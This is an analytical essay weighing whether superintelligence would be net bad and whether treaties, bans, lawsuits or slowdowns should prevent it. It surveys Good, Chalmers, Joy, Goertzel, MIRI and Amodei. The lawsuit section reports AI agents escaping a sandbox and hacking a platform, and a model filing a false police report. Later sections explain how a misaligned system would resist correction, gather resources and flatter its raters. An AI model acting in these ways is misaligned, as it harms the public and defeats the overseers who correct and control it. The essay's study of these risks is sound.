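# Should superintelligence be prevented? The assumption that a singularity would be harmful, and the evidence for and against it

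## What a singularity is and what "net bad" means

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period of change, driven by machines smarter than people, that would be too fast and deep for people to predict or steer. Some people want governments to prevent one, usually because they expect it to be a disaster. Many of their opponents reply that nobody can prevent it. Others think nobody yet knows whether such machines would leave the world better or worse off, and that people should try to find out before deciding.

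Superintelligence is AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, with each generation taking less time to develop than the last. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers, or humanity, want it to. Makers and humanity can want different things, so an AI could be aligned with a company or a government and still be bad for everyone else.

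The word "singularity" has had several meanings. The novelist Vernor Vinge, whose 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* spread the term, traced it to a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann about accelerating progress. Vinge thought von Neumann had only ordinary progress in mind, and he himself treated superhuman intellect as the essence of the singularity. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) distinguished three uses. Some writers mean any technological change rapid enough to have unpredictable consequences. Others mean a point at which speed and intelligence literally become infinite. If computers design computers, and speed doubles with every two years of the designers' own working time, then successive doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, and infinitely many fit into four years. Physics presumably forbids that. Chalmers himself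 means the intelligence explosion, whether or not anything becomes infinite.

None of these senses implies that a singularity would be good or bad. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who popularised the idea and looks forward to the event, defined it as an epoch "neither utopian or dystopian". Treder (2009), in *Singing the Singularity*, quoted that definition and criticised enthusiasts who admitted how uncertain the consequences were but still called the event desirable. The same criticism applies to someone who admits the uncertainty but still calls the event harmful.

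### Good's argument

The intelligence explosion comes from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on German codes during the Second World War. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, needed only a few lines for it:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
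3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and therefore better machines than itself.
4. Its successors could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The fourth step is the weak one, because a machine that can design a better machine may not be able to design a much better one. The missing assumption, which Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, is that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to create intelligent systems. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the forty-ninth is about a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. If the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5, intelligence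 levels off about 21 per cent above the starting point. Chalmers finds the thesis somewhat plausible, but considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion.

Writers often leave out the proviso in the last step. Chalmers's quotation of the passage ends just before it. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from a book on the dangers of AI, Barrat says that writers almost always omit two of Good's ideas. One is this proviso, and the other is the opening sentence of Good's paper: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine."

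Good was less optimistic than that sentence alone suggests. A few pages later he tried to estimate the machine's value, since it would be expensive to build. An economist had estimated that John Maynard Keynes was worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world. Good reasoned that an ultraintelligent machine must be worth far more, "although the sign is uncertain". He suggested a "megakeynes", a million times the value of Keynes, because the machine would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely. But he also raised the possibility that the human race would become redundant, and he wondered whether a machine could feel pain and whether its owners should dismantle it when it became obsolete. The first full statement of the intelligence explosion therefore left open whether the machine's enormous value would be positive or negative.

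In a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat found among papers kept by Good's former assistant, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" in the opening sentence of his 1965 paper should read "extinction". He thought international competition would prevent people from stopping a machine takeover. The two claims concern different questions, so the note doesn't simply reverse the earlier one. The 1965 sentence, written at the height of the Cold War, is about what would happen to humanity without the machine, while the 1998 note is about whether people could keep control with it. Someone could believe both, and would then think humanity is in serious trouble whether or not the machine is built.

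### How prevention became a question

People wanted to stop machines before computers existed. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) begins its timeline of early ideas about AI risk with the novelist Samuel Butler, who in 1863 predicted that machines would displace humans as the dominant power on Earth and urged people to destroy every one of them. The modern version of this view begins with Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), Joy described how he met Kurzweil, read part of Kurzweil's next book, and became sure that Kurzweil had understated the dangers.

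Joy worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics together because a robot or engineered organism, unlike a bomb, could make copies of itself. Nuclear weapons had also required rare materials and large facilities, at least for a time, while Joy thought knowledge alone would be enough to use the new technologies. He granted that each of them offered "untold promise", including cures for most diseases and longer lives, but asked whether people shouldn't proceed with great caution if their own extinction was a "likely, or even possible" outcome. The only realistic alternative he could see was "relinquishment", meaning limits on developing the technologies at all. IATP, an American institute for farm and trade policy, excerpted that passage when the essay appeared.

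If extinction is "likely", the case for relinquishment is nearly made, but very little follows from the claim that it is "even possible" until someone has said how probable it is and what humanity would give up by refusing. Joy listed the benefits but did not weigh them against the risk, and Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, did not press him on this. He answered that the developments were inevitable, as Vinge had said of the singularity in 1993, and asked for ethical guidelines and oversight.

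Chalmers's argument allows for prevention. He concludes that superintelligence will come "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create more intelligent ones. Situational defeaters are disasters and shortages of resources. Motivational defeaters arise when people, or the machines themselves, do not want to go on, or when somebody uses legal, financial or military means to stop those who do. He thought motivational defeaters were the most likely kind, though he doubted that active prevention could succeed indefinitely. When he asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy about prevention, the consensus was that the US government would not try it, for fear that a foreign power would develop superintelligence first.

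Chalmers took no position on whether people *ought* to want to stop. "We are uncertain about both facts and values," he wrote. He meant that nobody knows what the world after a singularity would be like, and even someone who did know might struggle to say how good it was.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel took this uncertainty as a reason for delay. *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) presents his idea as one way Chalmers's motivational defeaters might come about. People would deliberately build a mildly superhuman AI to block a singularity for good or delay it until humanity understood how to bring about a good one. A popular version, *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), gives the details. The Nanny would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, and it would have worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots. Its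 goals would include abolishing disease and scarcity, suppressing technologies that threatened its work, avoiding whatever a strong majority of humans would oppose, and handing over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure Goertzel admits he picked for convenience.

Goertzel's proposal rests on five premises: halting technological progress is impracticable; progress lets small groups do ever more damage with ever less skill and money; people are losing the ability to monitor it all; a Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that could be trusted to launch a good singularity; and a permanent or very long restraint on new technology is undesirable. Critics dispute that a Nanny would be much easier to build. GreaterWrong's *Nanny AI*, a short reference entry, reports Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's objection that a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all,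 of the problems of building a safe superintelligence. *First human upload as AI Nanny* adds that Goertzel's Nanny is still superintelligent and hard to control. That seems right, since a machine that is to people what people are to apes is a superintelligence on any ordinary definition. Goertzel's plan to delay the risks of superintelligence would therefore mean taking some of them first.

Unlike Joy's proposal, Goertzel's does not assume that superintelligence would be bad. Goertzel called the outcome of a singularity "radically uncertain" and wanted a good one eventually.

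### Four claims

Joy, Kurzweil, Chalmers and Goertzel were answering different questions. In arguments about prevention, people often run four claims together:

- A singularity will happen.
- It is dangerous.
- It is net bad, meaning worse in expectation than the baseline, once harms and benefits are weighed by their probabilities. The baseline is what would happen to people and the world if nobody built superintelligence.
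- People should prevent it.

None of these entails the next. Suppose a surgeon has scheduled an operation for Monday that kills one patient in ten and gives the other nine twenty more years of life. The patient can't tell whether the operation is dangerous from the fact that it will happen. A one-in-ten chance of death makes it very dangerous, but if this patient has two years to live without it, the operation offers an average of eighteen years instead of two and is well worth the risk. For a patient with a milder condition, who can expect nineteen years without it, the same operation is net bad, even though the risk of death is the same.

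Even in that second case, a ban might be a mistake. If the hospital refuses to operate and the patient goes instead to a clinic where half the surgical patients die, the patient's expected remaining years drop from eighteen to ten. A case for delay also does not have to begin with a finding of harm, since a surgeon who cannot tell whether an operation is net bad may sensibly postpone it for a week to get a scan.

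In arguing that a singularity would be net bad, people most often skip the step from danger to net harm. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of proposals for handling human-level AI, calls a risk catastrophic if it might do serious damage worldwide and kill ten million people or more, and existential if it threatens human extinction. Other writers define an existential catastrophe more broadly, as any permanent and drastic loss of what the future could have held. These definitions cover only the bad outcomes. A singularity could be enormously dangerous and still not be net bad, if its benefits were even larger or if the future without it would be worse.

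### The comparison

Written out, the claim that building superintelligence is net bad comes to this:

**p × (value if it goes well) + (1 − p) × (value if it goes badly) < value of the baseline**

Here p is the probability that things go well. Two outcomes are a crude stand-in for a whole range of them, but they are enough to locate the disagreements. With a little rearranging, the inequality gives a break-even probability, the value of p below which building is net bad:

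**break-even p = (baseline − badly) ÷ (well − badly)**

The numbers below are invented. They set the value of extinction at 0 and the value of a secure future without superintelligence at 1.

| Case | If it goes well | If it goes badly | Baseline | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large benefits, extinction if it fails | 10 | 0 | 1 | 10% |
| Modest benefits | 1.25 | 0 | 1 | 80% |
| Failure worse than extinction | 10 | −10 | 1 | 55% |
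| Precarious baseline | 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 5% |

Two people who both put the chance of extinction at 30 per cent can therefore disagree about whether to build. With p at 70 per cent, building is net bad in the row with modest benefits and better than the baseline in the other three. Even a good estimate of the risk is not enough to determine whether building is net bad.

The argument over p is mostly about alignment. Chalmers ties it to an old philosophical dispute. If David Hume was right, a system can have any values however intelligent it is, so a good outcome depends on what its designers manage to instil. Immanuel Kant held that full rationality brings morality with it, in which case an intelligence explosion might bring an explosion in morality too. Chalmers leans towards Hume without being certain. On Hume's view, the designers' job is risky because an AI built to see that human values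 are fulfilled might do so by changing those values.

Also, p is not fixed, because the chance of success depends on who builds the machine, when, and how carefully. The Singularity Institute, an early research group on AI risk, said it did not see its job as predicting whether the explosion would go well or poorly, since there would be no point in intervening if the outcome were predetermined. Building the machine this decade could be net bad even if building it in fifty years would not be, which is roughly what Goertzel was betting on.

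Other disputes are about values. Goertzel describes the quarrel that the AI researcher Hugo de Garis staged between "Terrans", for whom humanity's survival is all-important, and "Cosmists", who would not regret our disappearance if our successors were more intelligent and perhaps more ethical than we are. The two camps could agree on the probability of every outcome and still disagree about whether the same future would be good or bad. Chalmers similarly separates how good a world would be for him and those he cares about from how good it is that such a world exists at all. He thinks our replacement by machines would plausibly be bad in the first sense, and that there is a case that it would be good in the second. In a 1970 paper that lukeprog quotes, Good supposed that unconscious machines might outlive us, leaving nobody to experience anything. He gave that world a value of zero, and preferred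 it to many past human societies, whose misery he thought had made their value negative. People who agree about what is valuable may still disagree about how much of it superintelligence would produce, or about whether to count people who do not exist yet.

Good denied that the baseline is safe in his opening sentence of 1965, and the roboticist Hans Moravec did the same in 1988, in another passage lukeprog collects. Moravec accepted that intelligent machines threaten human existence but wanted them anyway, because sooner or later a virus, an asteroid or the swelling sun would destroy a culture too weak to respond. His argument proves less than he wanted, since the sun will not swell for billions of years and so gives no reason to hurry. Goertzel's worry about small groups with ever more destructive tools is more pressing because it concerns decades. But a ban on superintelligence alone would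 leave most of those tools in place, while the broader relinquishment Joy wanted was meant to remove many of them. The value of the baseline therefore depends partly on what else people decide to give up.

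## What proposals to prevent superintelligence assume

Campaigners have recently used a draft treaty, a public statement, a bill in the US Congress, a magazine essay and a lawsuit to argue for preventing superintelligence. Some of them think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. Others argue that the chance of disaster is too high, that AI companies have not shown they can build it safely, or that the public never agreed to it. A person can hold several of these views without believing that superintelligence would do more harm than good.

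### What the proposals would stop, and for how long

The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training any AI model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and supervision above 10²². DeepSeek had already used about 4 × 10²⁴ to train its R1 model, so the treaty would forbid new models that need as much computation as some existing ones, although people could keep using those. The coalition would also restrict research into algorithms that achieve more with the same computation. To make cheating harder, it would ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of sixteen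 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. The halt would last until researchers had solved the critical problems of alignment, potentially for decades.

The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, from late 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The ban would stay in place at least until a "broad scientific consensus" held that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. The institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, has collected 71,390 signatures. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, the signatories are the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety and include five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and political figures from both left and right. The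 two conditions, neither of which mentions benefits, are necessary but not sufficient for lifting the ban, so governments could keep it even after both were met.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. The announcement from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on all advanced AI development. The pause would end once a new federal regulator had clear rules and a review process in place. Companies that broke the law would face the "corporate death penalty" and individuals up to 20 years in prison. Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) that the sponsors had not yet released the full text when they announced the bill.

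Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence in two ways. A system counts if it can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first definition is much looser than the usual one, because a system only has to match people across a broad range. Leading models already match people at many tasks, so a court that read the words literally might apply the permanent ban to products already on sale.

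Three weeks later, in *Time* magazine, Andrea Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, urged governments to prohibit superintelligent AI now "instead of waiting for another warning shot" (*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, 2026).

The lawsuit goes furthest in one respect, because it isn't limited to superintelligence. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) was filed in a San Francisco court on 12 November by four American non-profits. They want a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying any new AI models, as Swenson reported for the Associated Press in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The practices they call unlawful include recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to build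 better AI, and the development of superintelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). On the day after the filing, no court had ruled on the claims and no defendant had responded.

### Which premises need net harm

The table sorts the arguments by what they assume. Most campaigners use more than one.

| Premise | Who argues from it | Must superintelligence be net bad? |
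|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe is nearly certain | Scher and colleagues, at first | It would be, on almost any values |
| The chance of catastrophe is too high | Scher and colleagues; Sanders and Casar; Miotti | Yes for a permanent ban, no for a delay |
| Builders have not shown that it is safe | Future of Life Institute; Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs | No, provided somebody could one day show it |
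| The public has not consented | Future of Life Institute; Sanders and Casar | No |

Scher and colleagues first treat human extinction as nearly certain, citing the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would cause it. They then consider how governments should respond if the chance were only around 10 per cent, which they say is the estimate of many experts. They conclude that this risk would be unacceptable too.

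These two figures lead to very different conclusions about building superintelligence. As before, extinction has a value of 0 and a secure future without superintelligence has a value of 1. If extinction is 99 per cent likely, building is net bad unless the good outcome is worth more than 100 times as much as the secure future. If extinction is 10 per cent likely, the good outcome only has to be worth more than about 1.11 times as much for building to be net good. Someone who expects superintelligence to end most disease could easily think the good outcome is worth more than that.

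So a 10 per cent risk of extinction doesn't by itself make building net bad. It may still be a good reason to wait. Suppose the good outcome is worth 10, and building today carries a 10 per cent risk. Building today is then worth 9 on average, far more than never building. If a delay would cut the risk to 2 per cent, at the cost of a twentieth of the good outcome's value, waiting is worth about 9.3 and beats both. If the delay would cost a tenth, waiting is worth only about 8.8, and building today is the better choice. (These numbers are invented too.)

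This is the relevant comparison for Scher and colleagues, who want a postponement. They acknowledge its drawbacks: lost benefits from AI, some risk of authoritarian abuse, the end of America's technological lead, leaks of sensitive information during inspections, and losses to industry and financial markets. They still think the agreement is worth pursuing because racing to superintelligence "poses even greater risks". That is plausible if a halt would make superintelligence much safer, but a reader who thinks alignment research would achieve little during the halt has less reason to accept the drawbacks.

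They also compare AI with the nuclear industry, where people take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. The comparison is a good argument for reducing the risk before going ahead, but a weaker one for never going ahead, since regulators let a reactor run once it meets their strict limits. People also accept a 10 per cent chance of death in some circumstances. The earlier patient with two years to live had good reason to have the operation. The neighbours of a planned reactor would refuse the same risk, because they never volunteered for it and can get electricity some other way. Superintelligence resembles the operation if the future without it is bleak, but it resembles the reactor if that future is reasonably safe.

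Sanders and Casar have a harder case to make, because they want the ban to be permanent. Sanders spoke of "potentially cataclysmic results" and Casar of "potential deadly consequences", so neither was claiming that disaster is nearly certain. Sanders also said he wanted to ban systems "that humanity cannot fully control". That wording would allow a superintelligence that people could control, but the definition in the summary is based on capability and makes no exception for controllable systems. To justify banning those too, the sponsors would have to believe either that nobody will ever be able to control a superintelligence or that even a controllable one would do more harm than good. They could reply that Congress can repeal any law, so legislators could lift even a permanent ban if they changed their minds.

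The phrase "While We Still Can" in Miotti's title implies that governments could lose the power to prohibit superintelligence. If so, governments that wait for conclusive evidence of harm may wait too long, which gives them a reason to act on a risk they have not yet measured. This argument assumes that a mistaken ban would be easier to undo than a mistaken decision to build. That is very plausible if building superintelligence would cause extinction, but less obvious if a ban would need a worldwide surveillance system that its operators might be reluctant to dismantle.

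### The burden of proof

Under the Future of Life Institute's first condition, the builders of superintelligence have to convince scientists that it would be safe, and nobody has to prove that it would be harmful. Someone who thinks it would probably be wonderful could sign the statement solely because they agree that the burden of proof should be on the builders.

Governments already treat some products this way. A drug regulator keeps a new medicine off the market until trials show that it is safe enough, even though some medicines awaiting approval will work very well and some patients will die without them. People accept this rule because they think approving a dangerous drug is usually worse than delaying a good one. The rule therefore depends on a belief about harm, but a weaker one than the belief that new drugs do more harm than good.

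The plaintiffs in the lawsuit want AI companies to live by the same rule as everyone else. In the complaint, quoted by Swenson, they object that AI companies alone get to present dangerous products as unavoidable, even "ones that could kill us all". They begin with incidents involving existing systems. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a supposedly protected environment and hacked another company's platform, and later that year an Anthropic model turned out to have sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. Public Citizen, another plaintiff, names bioweapons and cyberattacks in the headline of its announcement, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026).

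None of this requires superintelligence to be net bad, since a company can break the law however much good its products do. The incidents might justify an order to contain AI agents properly. But to justify the remedy they seek, a stop to all new models, the plaintiffs also need their broader allegation that the companies cannot keep their own systems from causing catastrophic harm.

The senator's office has a shrewder version of the argument, based on the companies' own promises. Meta said it would "stop development" and OpenAI said it would "halt further development" if the technology advanced faster than their ability to make it safe. Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. Companies that have made such promises can hardly object to being asked to show that they can ensure safety.

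It is hard to tell when any such condition has been met. The institute does not define a "broad" consensus. Nobody can test a superintelligence before building one, so scientists would have to judge from theory and from weaker systems. If they could never agree on that basis, the conditional ban would become permanent and need the same justification as a permanent one.

### Consent

The Future of Life Institute's second condition, public buy-in, is independent of the first. Its *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* criticises companies for pursuing a potentially dangerous technology without "broad public consent". Sanders similarly said that "the American people and people throughout the world" must determine the future, not a handful of technology oligarchs.

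This premise can hold even if superintelligence is harmless. A surgeon who operates on an unwilling patient wrongs that patient even if the operation succeeds. But eight billion people cannot consent in the way one patient can. The statement doesn't specify who would have to agree, how they would express their agreement, or what would happen if one country's public agreed and another's did not. People with diseases that superintelligence might cure could also object that they never consented to a ban.

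Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, reports that in a poll by the institute, 64 per cent agreed with the statement and 5 per cent supported the status quo. Enterprise AI World's *Several Top Names Call for Action* specifies that the 5 per cent refers to Americans. Even allowing for the fact that the institute was campaigning on the issue, the lopsided result suggests that very few Americans want development to carry on as it is.

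The poll is much weaker evidence that most Americans think superintelligence would do more harm than good. A conditional ban can appeal both to people who never want superintelligence built and to people who look forward to it but want it done properly. The wording also makes it easy to agree, because it mentions no drawbacks. To tell the two groups apart, a pollster would have to ask whether people would want superintelligence if scientists agreed that it was safe, and how many years they would wait for the medicines it might bring.

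### Slowing down without a ban

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, accepts much of what the campaigners say about the danger but rejects their conclusion. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI companies must slow how fast they make their models more capable. He was convinced of this because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and progress had sped up drastically since about the summer. He was also convinced by the July hacking incident, which had shown him that a more capable but no better aligned group of agents could do catastrophic damage.

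His plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, a step Anthropic immediately committed to taking. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where laws hinder such agreements. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He said explicitly that the plan does not mean halting technical progress.

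Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He thinks refusing to build it would either deprive people of such benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, so he does not assume, as a campaigner might, that a future without it would be secure. When people first called for a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones they had. He now sees a case for slowing down, saying that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

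Amodei's rivals partly agreed with him. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", as The Times of Israel reported in *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. In a reply quoted in Reece (2026), *Pacing the frontier*, OpenAI head Sam Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier and promised independent evaluators the same access. That promise covers Amodei's first step but sets no limit on speed, and neither Musk nor Altman was endorsing a ban. A petition from 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop the tools for slowing AI down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). President Trump dismissed these concerns, saying that "very negative forces" were raising fears about things that "won't happen", and that "whoever wins AI wins".

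Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to Amodei as the source of the plan because his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf asked whether such an industry should police itself. This objection applies the consent premise to the speed of development. It is strongest against the voluntary parts of the plan, since Amodei also wants governments involved and says that society must have a say.

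In a sequel published on 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and he believes that people can build AI safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. This reverses the burden of proof in the public statement, under which nobody builds superintelligence until scientists are convinced that it is safe.

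In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, supports pausing AI research as soon as possible and trying to negotiate an international slowdown. He wants to prevent dangerous systems from being built until people know "with high confidence" how to build them safely. Although he strongly supports a pause, he would have the United States resume research if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, going as slowly as it could without letting China build first.

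Lifland also estimated how much Amodei's measures would delay AI that can fully automate AI research. Anthropic has said that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making AI more capable. If that practice continued throughout the period of rapid progress, the median delay in Lifland's model would be about two weeks. The waiting period of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would cause a delay of about two months. These estimates are uncertain, and Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and a small first step, but both delays are much shorter than the year or two that he says would make the difference.

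### Whether the campaigners assume their conclusion

Opponents of prevention can fairly complain that many of these texts propose a remedy without first arguing that superintelligence would be harmful. Length is part of the reason. The Future of Life Institute wanted a succinct statement that would show how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence, and a sentence for thousands of people to sign is too short to include an argument about expected value. Scher and colleagues write at much greater length, but mostly to explain how a halt would work. They say they will not fully defend their view that companies are not on track to solve alignment, and they give only some general reasons for thinking it is hard.

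Many campaigners also think that people would give up little under a ban. The institute says that AI *tools* may bring "unprecedented health and prosperity", which implies that people can have most of what they want without superintelligence. If so, the good outcome would be only slightly better than the baseline, as in the earlier example with modest benefits, and building superintelligence would be justified only if it were very likely to go well. But the claim needs evidence, and it fits some proposals better than others. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would stop developers from training new tools as large as many of today's, and they admit that it gives up beneficial capabilities. Benefits that arrive decades late would also not reach the people who die in the meantime.

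Other campaigners see no need to discuss benefits because they think extinction outweighs everything else. But to make extinction as unlikely as possible, they still have to compare the risk from all causes with and without superintelligence. If superintelligence could protect humanity from engineered plagues or nuclear war, they have to argue that the danger it adds is greater than the dangers it might remove.

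Defenders of prevention answer that they don't need to prove net harm. Scher and colleagues say it is enough that success at alignment is "far from guaranteed". The mathematician Olle Häggström makes the same point in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), where he imagines someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog, somewhere near the Grand Canyon. In his analogy, Amodei's first essay proposed slowing to 50, but the sequel showed that the real figure was closer to 85. The driver should stop because he doesn't know where the edge is.

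This is a good argument for stopping until the fog clears. But it leaves out anything that might make stopping harmful, such as a passenger who needs a hospital or another car racing for the same road, which are just what Amodei worries about. It also doesn't support staying parked forever. If the fog lifted and the driver could see a safe road, he would need a new reason not to take it.

The defenders also make the same charge against their opponents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei opens with AI's great potential and the claim that all will be well if everyone does their job, and "doesn't try to argue with this so much as assert it". The complaint is mostly fair. Amodei explains how careful training, testing and a willingness to hold models back could lower the risk, but he doesn't show that they could make the risk of building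 superintelligence "very small". He needs to show this to reject a pause on the ground that people can build superintelligence safely.

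## The case that superintelligence would be harmful by default

Amodei believes that people can make the risk from superintelligence very small, but the researchers at MIRI, which produced the draft treaty, believe that superintelligence will kill everyone unless governments step in. In *The Problem*, a statement of MIRI's position, the institute's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent if there is no aggressive response soon. MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president Nate Soares argue for the same conclusion in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book that Scher and colleagues cite.

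They do not think that superintelligence has to end this way. MIRI expects that safe designs exist in principle, but it thinks finding them could take several generations of researchers. Disaster is the default in the sense that it is what they expect if developers carry on roughly as they are. The argument has four premises:

1. A system can be extremely intelligent and pursue almost any goal.
2. Almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to gather resources and to resist people who try to correct it.
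3. Developers cannot reliably choose which goals their systems end up with.
4. If they get a superintelligence's goals wrong, they may have no second try.

MIRI counts a system as having a goal if it persistently changes the world in ways that bring about a specific long-term outcome, so the argument doesn't require a machine that hates people or has feelings. The chess program Stockfish has the goal of winning in this sense, because it plays for a win however weak its opponent is and finds a new plan when the opponent blocks the old one. MIRI expects a superintelligence to have goals too, because any system that can finish long, complicated tasks in an unpredictable world must keep finding ways around obstacles. Companies are trying to build systems that can finish such tasks because customers will pay for them.

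### Intelligence and goals

Philosophers call the first premise the orthogonality thesis. Chalmers connected it with Hume, and the main objection to it is Kant's view that a fully rational being would also be moral. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, mentions a modern version of the objection, that a machine with more general intelligence might also reason better about morality. But he adds that the machine would need a motive to act on its conclusions, and followers of Hume doubt that intelligence alone would provide one.

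The thesis is plausible, but it doesn't show that disaster is likely, because it allows a brilliant system to pursue a good goal as well as a terrible one. For that, MIRI also has to show that most of the goals a system might end up with in practice are dangerous, and that developers cannot steer towards the safe ones.

### Why most goals would be dangerous

Suppose, as in MIRI's example, that a system's goal is to move a ball up a hill. People who get in the way are obstacles, just as a wall would be. If they switch the system off or change its goal, the ball stays at the bottom, so the system has a reason to stop them. It also has a reason to acquire energy, materials and influence, which are useful for almost any goal. Researchers call this tendency instrumental convergence, because very different goals call for the same intermediate steps. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and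 Hawthorne, 2026) credits the idea to Nick Bostrom and Steve Omohundro.

People would get in the way of a superintelligence because they use up resources and could build a rival with different goals. MIRI thinks that even a superintelligence with nothing to fear from people might kill them as a side effect, since self-replicating factories could make the planet too hot and polluted to live on within months.

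Some optimists reply that people would still be worth trading with, since in economics even a party that is better at everything can gain from trading with a weaker one. MIRI answers that people largely stopped relying on horses after they invented the car, and that trade loses its appeal when the stronger party can gain more by force.

A more serious objection is that a system could have a reason to gather resources without having a reason to kill everyone. A system with a limited goal, such as proving one theorem by Friday, would have little use for the rest of the planet. A system that gave even slight weight to human survival might leave people alone if it had to give up little to do so. In a reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues doubt that anyone could deter a hostile AI system vastly more powerful than humanity. They add that over thousands of years, even nation-states pose a serious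 risk of extinction-level catastrophe.

Limited goals would be reassuring, but Cappelen and colleagues expect companies to build AI workers with the open-ended goal of promoting the company's success, which often comes at someone else's expense. They also think market pressure works against harmless machines, because if a superintelligence flew off into space and left people alone, AI companies would go back to work on one they could exploit. Instrumental convergence is therefore a good reason to expect conflict between people and a badly aligned superintelligence, but a weaker reason to expect human extinction.

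### Whether developers can choose the goals

Yudkowsky and Soares describe AI systems as "grown, not crafted" in their book, as quoted by Lawfare. Engineers design a learning process that adjusts billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well, but nobody can reliably read the system's goals from those numbers. MIRI divides the difficulty into outer alignment, which means choosing a goal that would still be safe if a superintelligence pursued it to the limit, and inner alignment, which means getting that goal into the system. MIRI considers inner alignment more fundamental, because developers train and test a system's behaviour, and a system can behave well in training for many different reasons.

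MIRI's main illustration comes from evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors pass on their genes, but it produced creatures that want sugar and fat. Those wants were a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. MIRI expects AI systems to acquire similar stand-ins for the goals their developers intended, and to stray further from those goals as they become more intelligent.

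MIRI also does not think current training methods will fix this. In the best-known one, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a system's answers and developers adjust the system to produce answers people would rate highly. The method already encourages flattery, and it breaks down when people cannot understand the plans they are rating. OpenAI said in 2023 that its alignment techniques "will not scale to superintelligence".

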